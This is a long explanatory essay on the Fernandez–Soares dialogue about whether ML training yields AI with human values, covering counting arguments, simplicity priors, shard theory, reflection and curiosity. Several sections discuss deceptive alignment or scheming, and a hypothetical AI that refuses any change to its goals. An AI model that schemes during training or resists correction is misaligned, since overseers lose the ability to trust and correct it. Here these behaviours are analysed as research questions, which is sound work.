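# Ronny Fernandez and Nate Soares on what minds machine learning will find

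## The dialogue and the dispute behind it

In December 2023, Ronny Fernandez and Nate Soares's lightly edited chat log appeared on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. A 51-minute audio version is dated 19 December. The two discussed "what sorts of minds humanity is likely to find by Machine Learning", as the title puts it, if people keep building AI as they do now, by training large networks until they perform well. Such a mind might care about roughly the things humans care about, or its values might be alien to us.

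Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the podcast host Jim Rutt describes as a research nonprofit concerned with the foundations of safe artificial general intelligence. According to his introduction on another podcast, Clearer Thinking, he previously worked at Microsoft and Google. He is also a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Fernandez is less of a public figure. In an earlier recorded conversation, he and Ege Erdil went through counterarguments to the case for AI catastrophe that Katja Grace had collected in a post. He was suited to this conversation because he had some familiarity with the views of Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two writers on AI who are far more hopeful than Soares.

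### Four terms

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of numbers called weights, of which a large language model has billions. Gradient descent is the usual method for setting them. The trainer runs the network on examples, measures its error as a single number L (the loss), and computes how L would change if each weight moved slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

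w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

Here ∇L is the list of those sensitivities, one per weight, and η sets the size of the step. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a small random batch of the examples, and training takes a very large number of steps. People choose the examples and the measure of error, but they don't write the final weights by hand. The dialogue's title has the word "find" because training is a search among possible networks. Networks that differ a great deal inside may score equally well.

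An AI is aligned if its aims are good for the people it affects. Knowing what people want is different, since a capable system could predict human wishes accurately and be indifferent to them. Alignment by default is the hope that good aims will arise without anyone working to produce them. In a comment under the dialogue, Soares described the strongest version of this hope, which is that any model that does well at some task will be aligned even if no one tries to align it. This would be reasonable if the human way of doing well at tasks were nearly the only way, because training would then have little else to find.

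Shard theory, which Pope developed with Alex Turner, is an account of what values are and how a mind comes to have them. It holds that a value is an influence on decisions that particular situations trigger and reinforcement builds up, so that whatever led to reward has more influence the next time the circumstances are similar. A child who has enjoyed sweets, for example, acquires an influence towards eating sweets when they are in view, and an adult's values are a large collection of such influences. One reader of the dialogue recalled finding this confusing at first, having learned from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, to think of values as something like a utility function, which ranks all outcomes on a single scale. The difference also caused trouble in the dialogue, where one of the speakers mentions the shards that humans build their values up around. A commenter objected that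 shard theorists consider the shards to be the values themselves.

### From the essay to the chat

By early December 2023, Belrose and Pope had launched a website called AI Optimists and published an essay there, "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Their main reason is that developers can read and adjust every weight in a network and decide everything it perceives. Nobody has such power over a human, they argue, yet most humans turn out reasonably well.

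Much of this rests on a comparison with children, which Byrnes (2023) quotes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply of 1 December. Parents can offer role models, rewards and punishments, but they cannot directly change the connections in a child's brain to produce the behaviour they want. Most children still take on the values of their culture. Developers can change an AI's connections directly. If a network were secretly planning to kill its makers, Pope and Belrose argue, gradient descent would dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and repurpose it to improve performance. Developers can also reset the system's memory after each experiment and run it again under identical conditions, which psychologists can never do with a person.

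Soares (2023) responded within days in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, at the request of a friend who had predicted his reaction. He said at the outset that he had only skimmed the essay, then went through its claims one at a time. Pope and Belrose call AIs "white boxes", which Soares took as a claim about how well we understand them. He wrote that having the weights is a long way from knowing what goes on inside, and that interpretability (the study of a network's inner workings) moves slowly. He also worried that research explaining how networks think would probably show people how to build more capable ones before it showed them how to build aligned ones, so somebody would have to stop work on capabilities in the meantime.

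Soares had the same worry about tools that intervene directly on a network's internal states, though he granted that they would help. People would use such tools to develop a first theory of how artificial minds work, and first theories tend to fail in conditions nobody has tried. Newtonian mechanics had strong evidence behind it and still broke down at high energies. Scientists normally watch a theory fail, learn from the failure and start again, but Soares doubted that they would get a second attempt with a system that could overpower them. He also did not expect much from controlling what an AI perceives, because a clever system has many ways of telling a staged opportunity from a real one. He quickly dismissed the claim that human values are easy to learn, made a comparison with evolution, and said he was "unimpressed" overall.

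Pope replied in the comments that he had himself only briefly skimmed Soares's post and would answer even more briefly. He wrote that his point about white boxes concerned two kinds of optimisation and had almost nothing to do with interpretability. A black-box optimiser can only try a change and measure the resulting score, while a white-box optimiser such as gradient descent computes what each weight contributes to the error and corrects all the weights at once. Pope argued that this gives better control even to someone who has no idea how the system works inside. He said that Soares had also misread the passage on values, and he rejected the comparison with evolution altogether. He suggested, marking it as speculation, that Soares had matched the essay's wording to arguments he had already dismissed and repeated his old answers to them. He asked Soares either to read the essay properly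 or to leave it alone.

Pope was right at least about the white boxes, because Soares had answered a claim about understanding when the essay's claim was about control. But his point does not resolve one of Soares's other objections. Soares expects an AI to care about things that match what people want in the narrow conditions of training but stop matching when the conditions and the system's abilities change. Gradient descent computes corrections from the training examples, and calculating the gradient exactly does not show how the network will behave in a very different situation.

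Others in the thread regretted that the two sides were talking past each other. One wrote that hundreds of people, including the writer, had career decisions that depended on thinking these arguments through, and wished for a dialogue between someone with Soares's beliefs and someone with Belrose's. Belrose replied that she was willing to have one with Soares. She and Pope were also preparing posts that would address the pessimists' arguments more directly. One such post, the AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, later appeared on the site and disputes an argument closely related to the one Soares and Fernandez begin with.

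Soares's next published conversation on the subject was with Fernandez. Someone had suggested that Fernandez might understand the argument from Pope and Belrose's side and be able to translate it, and Soares invited him to chat.

### Should Soares have gone to the authors?

Many readers of the log thought this was a strange approach. One asked Soares why, after spending so much time on the matter, he didn't simply read the essay and talk to the people who wrote it. The commenter added that the essay was very well written. This is probably the 21 December comment that links back to the quick takes and had 73 points, a high score for a LessWrong comment.

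The longest answer came from a commenter who had read the essay but repeatedly failed to get much from it. They could not come close to passing an "ideological Turing test", which means stating a view so well that its holders would take you for one of them. They were willing to talk with Pope or Belrose but did not expect the conversation to go well. Discussing the essay with friends had helped more, though it sometimes felt like blind men feeling an elephant, and the dialogue had helped in the same way. Another reader also had trouble with Pope's writing but not with Belrose's, despite agreeing slightly more with Pope. This reader said that working out a very different view takes hours or days of guessing at the meaning and going back to check, and that a friend who has already translated it saves much of that work.

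Some commenters did not accept this. One, who found both authors perfectly clear, offered the hypothesis that people find a criticism hard to understand when it is correct and aimed at them. The person concerned asked not to have their motives examined in public. Another commenter asked how much the person had read about deep learning by academics who do not share LessWrong's worries about AI. This commenter wrote that Belrose's tweet-length argument against deceptive alignment (the idea that an AI might behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later) sounds compelling to someone who has read an ordinary deep learning textbook but not LessWrong. The commenter added that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should understand why it sounds compelling, well enough to confirm or refute it.

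Byrnes, also a pessimist, read the whole essay and posted a careful reply on the same site. He had already argued with Belrose about whether AI systems are white or black boxes, and by then he wanted everyone to drop both terms and agree on the underlying facts. It could take decades to explain to anyone's satisfaction why a language model answers "apple" rather than "banana". Yet anyone who trains such a model can look at all of its weights and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. Byrnes thought neither fact alone was enough reason for hope or fear. He also said the essay would not apply at all to future systems trained very differently from language models. Pope and Belrose could engage with these objections, whereas Pope mostly told Soares that he had missed the point.

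In another comment, the writer, apparently Fernandez, said that he had not taken the essay to be the subject of the chat and did not believe Soares had either. He thought they were discussing why he had changed his mind a fair bit after talking to Pope. If so, the complaint applies mainly to the quick takes, since Soares could ask Fernandez about that without first reading everything Pope and Belrose had published. Still, the log opens by presenting Fernandez as a possible translator for Pope and Belrose, so readers had some reason to expect an answer to the essay. Neither Pope nor Belrose was there to correct his account of their views, so the mistake about shards was not corrected until the comments.

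### The course of the conversation

The log has five headings. The first section, "The basic (counting) argument", argues that far more minds do well in training than have good values, so training will probably find one that lacks them. "Evolution / Reflection Process is Path Dependent" covers how humans came by their values and what happens when a mind examines and revises its own. A process is path dependent when its end point depends on the order and accidents of its steps, so two minds with similar beginnings could end up far apart. The next section is "Summary and discussion of training an agent in a simulation".

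The next part of the log is "Alignment problem probably fixable, but likely won't be fixed". It surprised readers who knew Soares only for his pessimism. He told Fernandez that he does not think alignment is all that hard, but that he expects disaster because there are many hurdles and humanity will trip over at least one of them. One commenter, who believes the problem can be solved fairly soon, found this "disturbingly compelling" because it meant that a pessimist could share that belief and still expect disaster. The log closes with "Discussing whether this argument about training can be formalized", which is about whether the opening argument can be turned into mathematics.

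The same commenter was less pleased with the rest and posted a summary of it. In the summary, Fernandez has some hope for deliberate training. He expects developers to reward AI systems for doing many things that people want, and thinks the systems may pick up human values well enough along the way. Soares replies that there are many ways to get anything done, so a system that does what its trainers ask doesn't necessarily share their values. The commenter complained that the two took most of the conversation to get this far because they spent it establishing that alignment by default is very unlikely, which both already believed.

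## The counting argument and its numbers

The argument that opens the dialogue has four steps:

1. Very many programs, or settings of a network's weights, would do well in training.
2. Few of these have values that are good for people.
3. The search does not favour those few.
4. Training will therefore probably find a program with other values.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, describes the general pattern. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to draw an X, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". Most of the disagreement is about whether such a reason exists. Gradient descent might heavily favour some programs over others, in which case we could infer little from their numbers alone.

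To see how much depends on this, write W for the set of programs that do well in training and G for the set of programs with good values. Each program h also has a weight π(h), which is how strongly the search leans towards it before it has seen any data. These weights make up the search's prior, or inductive bias. The chance of good values is then

P(good values | does well) = Σ π(h) over all h in both W and G ÷ Σ π(h) over all h in W

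If all the weights are equal, the chance of getting good values is the proportion of well-performing programs that have them. If 10,000 programs perform well and ten of them have good values, that chance is one in a thousand. If each of the ten instead has 10,000 times the weight of each of the others, the chance is about 91%, even though the proportion is the same.

A common prior favors shorter programs by halving a program's weight with each additional bit. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so k bits single out one option among 2^k. Under this prior, if a program needs k more bits than its rivals to have good values, the odds of finding it are roughly 2^-k to 1. The dialogue's strangest numbers come from this kind of reasoning.

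### From 10,000 bits to 100

Fernandez told Soares that he used to put the chances of alignment by default at around 2^-10000:1, and that he thought he could still defend that figure for a search over Python programs. Soares took him to mean that a full description of human values needs about 10,000 bits. On that reading, the odds against hitting those values by drawing programs at random are 2^10000 (a number with 3,011 digits) to 1.

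Fernandez was less sure about trained networks. As Soares understood him, Fernandez couldn't rule out that human values would take very few bits to specify in that case. Soares replied that he could see enough ways for a trained model to turn out that it would still take at least 100 bits. He explained in a later comment that he imagined at least 33 or so knobs with at least ten settings each, all of which have to be right before the AI does anything valuable with the universe. That makes 10^33 combinations, or about 2^110. He doesn't say in the comment what the knobs are, so this is a guess at the size of the space.

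Soares also came to think that the 10,000 bits measured the wrong thing. That figure is the number of bits needed to describe human values to someone who has only Python's standard library. He argued that the relevant number is how many more bits one needs once the training observations are given. For example, a ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits to specify from nothing, but 20 bits are enough to identify it for someone who already has a directory of a million numbers that includes it.

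The formula shows why he was right about this. Every program in W has to fit the training data, so any information they all need to do so adds the same number of bits to the numerator and the denominator, and cancels. If 9,900 of the 10,000 bits were of this kind, the odds would be 2^-100, not 2^-10000. For a language model the shared part could be large, because people write constantly about what they want, and a good predictor of their writing has to capture much of that. The remaining bits are those needed to make a system act on those wishes as well as predict them. There could be few of them, but we can't determine how few by starting from the complexity of human values.

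### Are these probabilities at all?

One commenter called the 2^-10000 figure "straightforwardly insane". The commenter argued that Fernandez had since changed his view by thousands of orders of magnitude, which should essentially never happen to someone whose probabilities mean anything. Fernandez had then made another claim of the same form about Python, rather than concluding that his way of producing such numbers was broken. The commenter saw nothing resembling probabilistic reasoning here, and suspected a much milder case of the same fault in people who put the chance of AI catastrophe above 90%. The commenter was also puzzled by Soares's number, because in the log Soares first says "100:1" and then guesses that the truth is more extreme than 2^-100:1.

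Soares answered that "100:1" was a typo for 2^-100:1, and that he had meant the figure to hold only inside a simple model of alignment by default in its strongest sense. He seriously doubted that Fernandez's betting odds had ever been near 2^-10000. His own were nowhere near 2^-100, because the knobs might be correlated or he might be wrong about which programs gradient descent favours, and the chance of either is far greater than 2^-100. Any attempt by people to align the system would also change the situation entirely. He said he had been trying to find out whether he and Fernandez disagreed about how a space of programs weighted by length differs from a space of trained models weighted by how easily gradient descent reaches them.

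This refutes the charge that either man believed the numbers literally. A short reply, apparently from Fernandez, also said he had meant the reasonable thing that other people knew he meant. But once we allow for doubt about the model, the size of the exponents stops mattering. Suppose someone is 95% confident in the model and thinks that, if it is wrong, alignment by default has a 10% chance. Their overall estimate is then about 0.5%, whether the model's own figure is 2^-100 or 2^-10000. That estimate depends on the 95% and the 10%, which don't come from counting bits.

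The commenter made a similar point after another reader had defended Fernandez along these lines. The commenter would have accepted an admission that one half-baked heuristic gives 2^-10000, but objected that people call such heuristics "models" and then give them far more weight in decisions than their quality justifies. Someone else replied that this would be a fairer complaint about an essay than about a chat between two people who could leave the caveats out. That seems right about the tone of the log, but how much confidence the model deserves still depends on what gradient descent favours.

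### The trouble with GPT-3

In the log, a speaker says that the prior is still so wide that a counting argument "more-or-less works". A commenter objected that it would work equally well as an argument that GPT-3 could never happen. Only some of the hacks that give a low error in training are also useful to people, yet training found a useful one.

Zack M. Davis develops this objection in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between a pessimist named Doomimir and a more hopeful visitor named Simplicia. Simplicia points out that GPT-4 and Midjourney exist even though almost no programs speak fluent English or produce photorealistic pictures. Her favourite example is a small network that researchers trained on some of the addition problems modulo a prime number, which is arithmetic on a clock face with that many hours. The network learned to place the numbers on a circle and use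 trigonometry to work out where the sum falls, and it then answered problems that were not in its training data. It learned this method even though countless other functions fit the training examples and give wrong answers elsewhere.

Doomimir objects that modular addition has a single consistent solution and that goodness is nothing like it. On a messier task, he says, a search that finds something that appears to work will also pick up odd behaviour on unusual inputs, and a powerful system could push the world towards those inputs. Simplicia doesn't claim to have ruled this out, but she thinks it depends on facts about deep learning that nobody can settle by counting.

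Belrose and Pope quantified the same objection in a February 2024 essay for AI Optimists. They were criticising a narrower argument about scheming, another name for deceptive alignment. According to that argument, almost any goal could motivate a schemer, whereas an honest system needs a fairly specific one, so there are "more" schemers and training will probably produce one. Belrose and Pope parodied this by arguing that, by the same reasoning, training should produce networks that merely memorise their training examples. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while a memoriser can do anything on other inputs, so there are more memorisers.

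They applied the parody to a network trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, which allows 19,999^100,000,000 different tables of answers. The training set had 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 of the tables get all 992 right. The share of these that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, but real networks trained on the task do generalise.

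Gradient descent avoids the bad solutions even though networks can represent them. Belrose and Pope cite Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on other examples. Many were close to the solution that ordinary training reached, which was 98.5% accurate on new examples, so gradient descent passes close to many bad solutions without reaching them. Belrose and Pope also note that wider networks can represent more functions, most of them bad, but usually generalise better than narrow ones.

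They attributed the mistake to a misuse of the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome equal probability when we have no reason to think one more likely. The rule's results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a 50% chance. They put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

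### Counting programs instead of functions

The best reply to the parody was that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted programs. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had used a counting argument in an earlier talk, illustrated this with points that lie on a straight line. Only one function is that straight line, while a great many functions memorise the points and do something arbitrary between them. But a huge number of programs compute the straight-line function, because one can take the shortest of them and keep adding bits that do nothing.

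Suppose that programs are strings of 100 bits, that specifying the line takes 20, and that listing the points takes 50. The other 80 bits of a line program can be anything, so 2^80 strings compute the line. Programs that memorise the points have only 50 bits left over, so there are at most 2^50 of them, however they use those bits. Programs for the line therefore outnumber the memorisers by a factor of about a billion. Counting programs automatically gives more weight to simple functions, so it leads us to expect networks to generalise, as they do.

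Byrnes later made the same point about goals in a comment under the AI Optimists essay. He wrote that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin" because a simpler specification leaves more bits free to take any value. A program that specifies helpfulness as its goal is longer than one that leaves the goal blank and pursues whatever the stray bits in its memory encode. By this reckoning, both counting and simplicity favour random goals, even though networks generalise well. Davis had given the essay a grudging +9 in a review, but cut this to +1 after reading the comment.

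Davis still asked what the counting adds if simplicity sets the weights, which is hard to answer. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be very confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though nearly all possible guesses about the bias are wrong. One defender of the argument replied that under every reasonable weighting he could think of, the undesirable generalisations still outweigh the desirable ones. Davis asked why this reasoning did not also rule out image classifiers, or chat assistants that follow instructions in languages missing from their instruction training.

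He also pointed to a video game in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right, and ignored the coin when they moved it. Varying the coin's position in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix this. An astronomical number of strange policies would also have fitted the varied episodes, and Davis suggested that training did not produce them because they are more complicated than going for the coin.

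Byrnes's answer shows what the two sides disagree about. He argued that if an AI understands it is in training and can plan ahead, *every* goal fits the training data, since behaving well for now is the best way to pursue any of them. More varied data then can't distinguish a schemer from an honest system the way it distinguished the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the right-hand edge. The game agent was far from capable of such planning, and Byrnes was not sure that this was a good way to think about current language models either. He agreed that if we have other reasons to set scheming aside, counting arguments are negligible evidence for doom. He also accepted that deception takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story, which counts slightly against deception.

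Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming Belrose and Pope had criticised, defended a more modest position. He argued that it may have been reasonable to give overfitting serious weight before anyone had the evidence, and that finding out gradient descent does not overfit doesn't oblige us to think scheming unlikely while we remain ignorant of gradient descent's other biases. This is fair, but it only supports keeping the possibility open, while the dialogue concludes that bad values are *probable*.

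For Soares and Fernandez, then, the step about the search can't be that training is equally likely to find any program that does well. Training strongly favours some of these programs over others, in large part for their simplicity. The argument also needs the claim that the simplest programs to fit the data don't have good values. Davis himself thinks the simplest generalisation need not be the one we want. Whether it is depends on how long a description of good values has to be once the data are given, which Soares said they should have been discussing all along.

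### What a formal version can prove

Belrose complained in the comments that she knew of no mathematics behind the counting argument for scheming, only informal talk. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) have since done some mathematics on a related question in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They suppose that people value states of the world according to a function f, while training gives an agent a similar function g. The agent then optimises the world for g with ever greater power. They call g catastrophic if, in the limit, the expected value of f falls to the lowest level it can reach.

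In their continuous model, a state of the world is a point in [0,1]^n, and both functions are continuous and run from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that f and g rarely differ by much:

Pr[ |g(x) − f(x)| > α ] < β

Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic g exists for every f and for all α and β between 0 and 1, however small. Roughly, g is a copy of f with a tall, thin spike added at the state people like least. The spike is narrow enough for g to satisfy the guarantee, but a powerful enough optimiser finds it. Similarly, in a simpler model with finitely many states, only exact agreement between f and g rules out catastrophe if people regard no state as perfect. One example is a railway junction with four possible settings. The agent agrees with its makers about three and gives the top score to the fourth, which causes a crash.

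They also consider an agent that cares about everything people care about but makes different trade-offs. For example, a restaurant system might value both meals served and customer satisfaction. It could weigh the two so that more of either is always better, yet the best outcome it can attain is the maximum number of meals with no satisfaction at all.

These theorems show that harmful functions can pass even a strict test. In terms of the formula, some members of W lie outside G. The theorems do not give the weight of those members, and Cross and colleagues say they have shown nothing about how likely training is to produce such functions. They describe the spike as not particularly natural and expect that under a strong guarantee the most natural functions will serve people well. Estimating the danger would require a prior over the functions that training might produce.

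A preference for simplicity is the obvious candidate, but the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Cross and colleagues note that one can likely make the probability of a given function as large or as small as one wants by choosing a different universal machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. A language with a built-in command for human values would describe them in a few bits. Changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and theorists often ignore this constant. Here it could easily be 10,000 bits, equal to Fernandez's entire original figure.

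In the last part of the log, one speaker finds the argument hard to formalise for much the same reason. It rests on the claim that a model has "a lot of ways" to do well in training, and the speaker doesn't know how to make that formal. The speaker also wonders what formality adds in the case of Python programs. It at least gives a definite measure there, since one can count the characters. For trained networks, a program's weight in the count is how readily gradient descent reaches it, and nobody can calculate that for a large model. Hubinger preferred to count settings of the network's parameters, but a critic reminded him that he had said we know too little about them to do so. He replied that he uses the most realistic prior he can reason about, such as one that favours small circuits or fast programs.

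A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Deep Learning Is Function Approximation*, claims that no rigorous analysis from first principles has ever computed any aspect of a deep learning model beyond toy settings, and that a major obstacle is the lack of a suitable definition of simplicity. One reader of the dialogue thought that Soares and Fernandez could skip the formalism and train many models to see whether they generalise alike.

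## Evolution, reflection and the range of possible values

Humans are the only known capable minds with human values, so the origin of those values matters to the argument. Evolution gave people drives such as hunger, curiosity and affection for their children. People then reflect on these drives, endorsing some, restraining others and building ideals on them. Evolution and reflection are both path dependent, according to the log's second heading. If that is right, a mind made another way could be as capable as a human and want very different things.

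### Starting drives and later revisions

Pain shows how much evolution's results depend on its history. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that pain began as a reflex that pulled a limb away from harm, perhaps without involving a brain. As animals came to do more complicated things, evolution added a central signal for "don't do that again" and connected the body's heat and cold sensors to it. Humans can also predict pain, so an action feels bad before they take it. Evolution built each addition on what was already there. An engineer could instead make a system that predicts the results of its actions, scores those results and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. The chess program Stockfish plays better than any human without feeling pleasure or pain.

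A mind's starting drives are one matter, and where it ends up after revising them is another. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone tells it that it would be happier if it cared about happiness. The AI correctly predicts that its future self would be glad of the change, but also that this self would spend resources on being happy and make fewer cubes. It therefore declines, just as a person would decline a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes. If U is what an agent values now, it judges a possible new aim v by

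value of adopting v = E[ U(world) | the agent's future self pursues v ]

The agent judges every alternative aim by U, so U itself usually ranks best. Two agents with different aims could both reason perfectly in this way without their aims becoming any more similar.

This shows only that the end point depends on the starting point. Path dependence also involves the order of the steps, which matters more for minds like ours, whose drives conflict. Someone who decides that family comes before strangers may then reject an argument for charity that would have persuaded them a year earlier, and the rejection will affect how they judge the next argument.

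Soares gave an example of the same problem in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. Suppose that developers trained an AI to think as the mathematician John von Neumann would have thought in many situations. The AI might use this way of thinking to work out that it is not human, since it thinks much faster and can read its own memory directly. It might then conclude that humans are aliens trying to use it to secure their future, and that it should examine its own motives before helping them. Soares thought this could be exactly where von Neumann's way of thinking *should* lead a mind that did not share his motives. If so, an AI that copied human methods of reflection could still reach different conclusions from humans.

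### What other minds might share with humans

Shard theorists have a reason to expect more overlap. One speaker in the log, apparently Soares, took them to be arguing that the shards around which humans build their values are "very proximal to minds", meaning that many kinds of mind would have them. A commenter reminded him that, for shard theorists, the shards *are* the values. If so, a mind with many of our shards already shares much of what we care about, whereas two minds could build different values from the same shards if shards were only raw material. The question is then how many of our shards a mind would acquire.

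To explain human values, shard theorists look to childhood more than to evolution. When Pope appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023), the host, Daniel Filan, described shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. On this view, evolution shaped people's values indirectly. It supplied a system of rewards and a way of learning, and each person's values then formed through experience. If we knew a person's reward system, way of learning and experiences, we would learn nothing more about their values from knowing how evolution had produced the first two.

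In the discussion of *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, one participant raised a related worry: rerunning evolution under similar pressures could produce creatures that were equally fit, and perhaps behaved alike, but would find each other's ideal worlds nearly worthless. The reply was that neither its writer nor Pope wanted to imitate evolution and hope for the best. Pope was proposing a detailed account of how values form in a person, which suggested a relatively simple way to recreate the important part of that process in an AI.

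That avoids evolution's accidents only if the important part includes little of what those accidents produced. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Yudkowsky gives the example of animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. He argues that most of the information about fur is not in the weather, because another species might not respond to cold this way. An animal needs more innate machinery to grow fur in response to cold than to grow it regardless. He makes the same point about the Soviet project to raise a "New Soviet Human" by training children in particular ways, which still produced the old kind of human.

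The log's third section is about training an agent in a simulation, and Yudkowsky's point applies to any plan to raise an AI in a copy of the human environment. Even a perfect copy could fail if the learner did not respond to it as a child does. Developers would first have to find out which parts of the human reward system are relevant, and then build them in.

Shard theory also gives reasons to expect differences. If reinforcement builds up values, a mind that never learns to read will probably not come to value reading. Some shard theorists expect reflection to be common among systems that learn by reinforcement in complicated environments, because these systems need some way to settle conflicts between their values. They compare this to bargaining towards a position in which no value can be satisfied more without another being satisfied less. But there are usually many such positions,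 and the one a mind reaches depends on which values it has and how strong each one is.

### Do humans agree on reflection?

A speaker in the dialogue says that most humans with working brains have absorbed similar enough values, and similar enough ways of reflecting, to "converge to roughly the same place". In a comment on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, someone quotes Soares making a stronger claim, that the result should not depend on which people do the work, since human reflection ought to have a "path-independent attractor-well". An attractor is a state that a process approaches from many starting points, as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. This claim is compatible with the log's heading about path dependence, which it seems to contradict, if humans all start in the same bowl and other minds may start in different ones.

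One commenter on the dialogue offered a weaker version of the remark. Person A loves seafood and hates pizza, and person B has the opposite tastes. Reflection won't make them agree about dinner, but both would think highly of a world in which people eat the food they find tasty. The commenter thought it plausible that most people's preferences converge once we describe them abstractly enough, perhaps on a wish for everyone to flourish. Such a world needn't be uniform, since a very abstract goal can be met in an enormous number of ways.

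A and B still have different values, though. They have found a world that suits them both, which is easy because neither minds what the other eats. If A came to believe that eating pizza was wrong and wanted nobody to eat it, "everyone eats what they like" would no longer satisfy A. Many moral and religious disagreements are like this. The weaker claim, that people with different values can find a world that suits them all, may still be enough for practical purposes, because a future can be good for people without being anyone's first choice.

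The agreement is much harder to extend to an AI that wants titanium cubes. We can describe a world in which A, B and the AI all get some of what they like, but describing it doesn't give the AI a reason to leave any metal unused. A and B can easily share a world because neither wants all the food in it, and because most people care at least a little about others.

Human agreement is also weak evidence about which other minds would agree with us. Billions of people share one evolutionary history and roughly one kind of brain, so their agreement is closer to a single observation than to billions of independent ones. Humans would agree with each other whether all capable minds converged or only minds with human machinery did, so we can't use their agreement to choose between these hypotheses.

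We can't check directly whether even humans would end up with very different values after reflection, because nobody has seen a human finish reflecting. A commenter elsewhere on LessWrong doubts that such an end point exists. Rewards and punishments continually make small changes to the brain, and the commenter thinks moral development is so sensitive to chance events and the order in which they happen that what people would ultimately want is probably not a coherent notion.

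### The case of curiosity

Curiosity is a good candidate for a value that any capable mind would share, because a system that never investigated anything would learn very little. One speaker in the dialogue replies to such arguments that people can insist any flying device must flap its wings, "and that won't constrain airplane designs". Anything heavier than air needs lift to fly, but birds flap to get it and aircraft don't. A commenter parodied this reply, writing that people can insist any thinking device must reflect on its thoughts, and that won't constrain the design of minds. The parody shows the limits of the comparison. We now know that flight requires lift and not flapping, but we don't know in advance whether curiosity is like lift or like flapping.

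Soares tried to answer this in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He wrote that people confuse valuing curiosity for its own sake with the drive that evolution gave them and with a set of useful behaviours. An AI probably has to notice what surprises it and look for explanations, but that doesn't mean it will enjoy doing so or value it as an end.

The supplement describes how an AI could do this work without any such feeling, by calculating the value of information:

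value of information = expected value of the best choice after learning the answer − value of the best choice now

Suppose that a patch of ground has a 1% chance of hiding treasure worth 1,000 and that digging costs 50. Digging blind has an expected value of 10 − 50 = −40, so it is better to walk on, which is worth 0. With a perfectly reliable detector, one would dig only when the treasure was there, for an expected value of 1% × (1,000 − 50) = 9.5. The detector is worth using if it costs less than that. Soares and Yudkowsky grant that the benefits of information are often hard to foresee, but a mind could notice which kinds of oddity have been worth investigating in the past and set aside some time for them. They think a superintelligence would most likely work this way, though it might start with a curiosity drive and replace it later.

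A comment under the dialogue, apparently by Byrnes, gives more weight to the curiosity drive. He compares evolution to a huge search over brain designs and reward functions, with reinforcement learning within each lifetime. If humans ran such a search for AI, he would strongly expect the result to have a reward for curiosity. Animals much simpler than humans have an innate curiosity drive, and researchers already use curiosity rewards in work on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. However, he expects programmers to write the reward function by hand rather than find it by blind search, and to include curiosity because the system won't learn well without it.

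A commenter on Soares's post similarly argued that a superintelligence could arrive at curious behaviour through planning, but that it first has to become superintelligent, and a curiosity drive helps a learner improve through free play.

Another commenter there thought that animals have these drives because of their particular circumstances. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. A robot cat could receive a trained network on its first day and adjust to its new body within minutes. A fleet of such robots could pool everything they learned. Each robot might stubbornly act on one theory of the world until the robot succeeded or was destroyed, and the shared network would learn from the result. The fleet would explore a great deal even though no robot was curious. The commenter added that GPT-4 did very well without such drives built in. That is evidence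 that curiosity isn't strictly required, but Byrnes may still be right about systems that learn mostly by reinforcement.

Even if he is right, Byrnes thinks curiosity makes alignment harder. Another commenter had suggested that an AI saving someone from a burning house should be curious enough to consider every option. Byrnes answered that this kind of curiosity affects whether the rescue succeeds, while alignment concerns whether the AI is trying to rescue him. He does not want an AI that cares about his welfare but is also curious about how people behave when they are on fire, and so feels torn about saving him.

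He quoted Scott Alexander's remark that scientists have occasionally made colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before drowning. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Alexander also doubts that rewarding an AI for seeming curious would produce the kind of curiosity people have in mind. The AI might uncover lost Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system.

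Byrnes thinks developers could plausibly switch off the curiosity drive once a system was intelligent enough to seek information for a purpose. He has read extremely boring books because they would help him achieve something he wanted. The other commenter worried that an AI without curiosity would fail to notice a fire hose or a hot floor. Byrnes compared this to saying that a chess program needs an innate urge to protect its queen. AlphaZero plays well without one because it can learn when losing the queen is bad. By the same reasoning, a capable AI that wanted to save him would understand why it should look around the room.

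### Evolution as evidence about training

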